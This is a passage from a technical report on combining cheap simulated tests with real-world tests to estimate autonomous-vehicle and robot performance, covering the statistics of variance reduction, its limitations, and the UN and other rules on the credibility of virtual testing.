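They also tried to improve a poor correlation by training a small neural network to predict the realistic test's result from the cheap test's result and facts about the scene. The pairs used for training can't be reused in the estimate. For the robot, training on 50 of the 200 pairs raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62, but the variance fell by only 6%. The paper says this reduction would otherwise have required 38% more real tests, but its reported variances imply about 6% more. The higher figure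 seems to leave out the 50 pairs used for training.

Another of their experiments compares two kinds of simulation from the nuPlan driving dataset. In the simpler kind, other road users follow fixed paths, and in the more realistic kind they react to the car. The two simulations' results had a correlation of only about 0.43 for the share of runs in which the car came within one second of a collision at junctions. The correlation was 0.79 for the error in the car's path near long vehicles, and there, adding simpler runs to 350 realistic ones gave the same precision as 715 realistic runs alone. A simpler test can thus be useful for one measure and nearly useless for another, even with the same software and data.

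The method estimates only averages, so it can give an average closest distance of 9.6 metres but not how often the car passes within half a metre of a cyclist. Luo and colleagues name this as a limitation and leave rare, severe outcomes to later work. They also assume that all cases are a random sample of the conditions the car will meet, although companies tend to collect the interesting ones. A team that adds its flagged clips to the sample therefore has to weight each group by its share of all the clips, as in the track example above.

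Research on robot arms has also addressed this problem. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) notes that most studies report success rates from only 20 to 40 real trials. It combines such trials with many simulated ones through prediction-powered inference, a close relative of control variates, and gets tighter confidence bounds when the simulation predicts the real results well enough. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) instead tries to choose the most informative real trials, up to a limit of 100. It uses a statistical model of the results so far to help pick the next camera position, table height and object position.

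### What regulators ask of simulated evidence

Regulators have begun to accept simulation as part of a safety case if the manufacturer shows that the simulation can be trusted. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted international rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. One version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other, Global Technical Regulation 26, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

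Neither regulation was binding on manufacturers by early October 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July, and it takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. Each country decides whether to put the global regulation into national law. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the text into its regulations.

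The rules combine virtual, track and road tests. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. An amendment from June 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires them to document each simulation toolchain's purpose and limits. This is sensible, given how much the correlation varied between measures in Luo's experiments. Showing that a simulator reproduces the distance to other cars at junctions, for example, wouldn't justify using it to count missed pedestrians in fog.

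According to Sidley's analysis of the draft, authorities would also judge whether the test environments are suitable, and could ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* cites a paragraph of Regulation 185 under which assessors look at whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough situations to support the safety case. Foretellix sells software for measuring such coverage, so it has an interest in making the requirement sound demanding. Coverage alone also wouldn't reveal the problem with the pale jackets, because a team could simulate every combination of fog, distance and clothing with a uniform filter and still get the wrong answer in many of them.

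Older rules already addressed the credibility of virtual testing. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance that a human must supervise, has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on fully automated vehicles, calls for criteria to assess the results of such toolchains.

Two voluntary standards are also relevant to the evidence. UL 4600 covers the safety case for autonomous products, and ISO 21448 is the international standard for SOTIF, the framework for hazards that arise although nothing has broken. A triggering condition is a circumstance that sets off such a hazard, like low sun behind a pedestrian. According to guidance from the University of York, simulation can show that a system copes with known triggering conditions but is less suited to unknown ones, so some tests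 with real vehicles will always be necessary. A manufacturer has to validate the simulation's fidelity before using it to justify fewer real-vehicle tests.

None of this sets a minimum for how closely a simulation must match reality. Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A manufacturer therefore has to argue that its simulator is good enough. Results from random cases run both in simulation and in reality would be strong evidence, because an assessor could recalculate the correlation and see how much the simulated runs add. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the issues still to be settled in separate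 UN talks on letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations.
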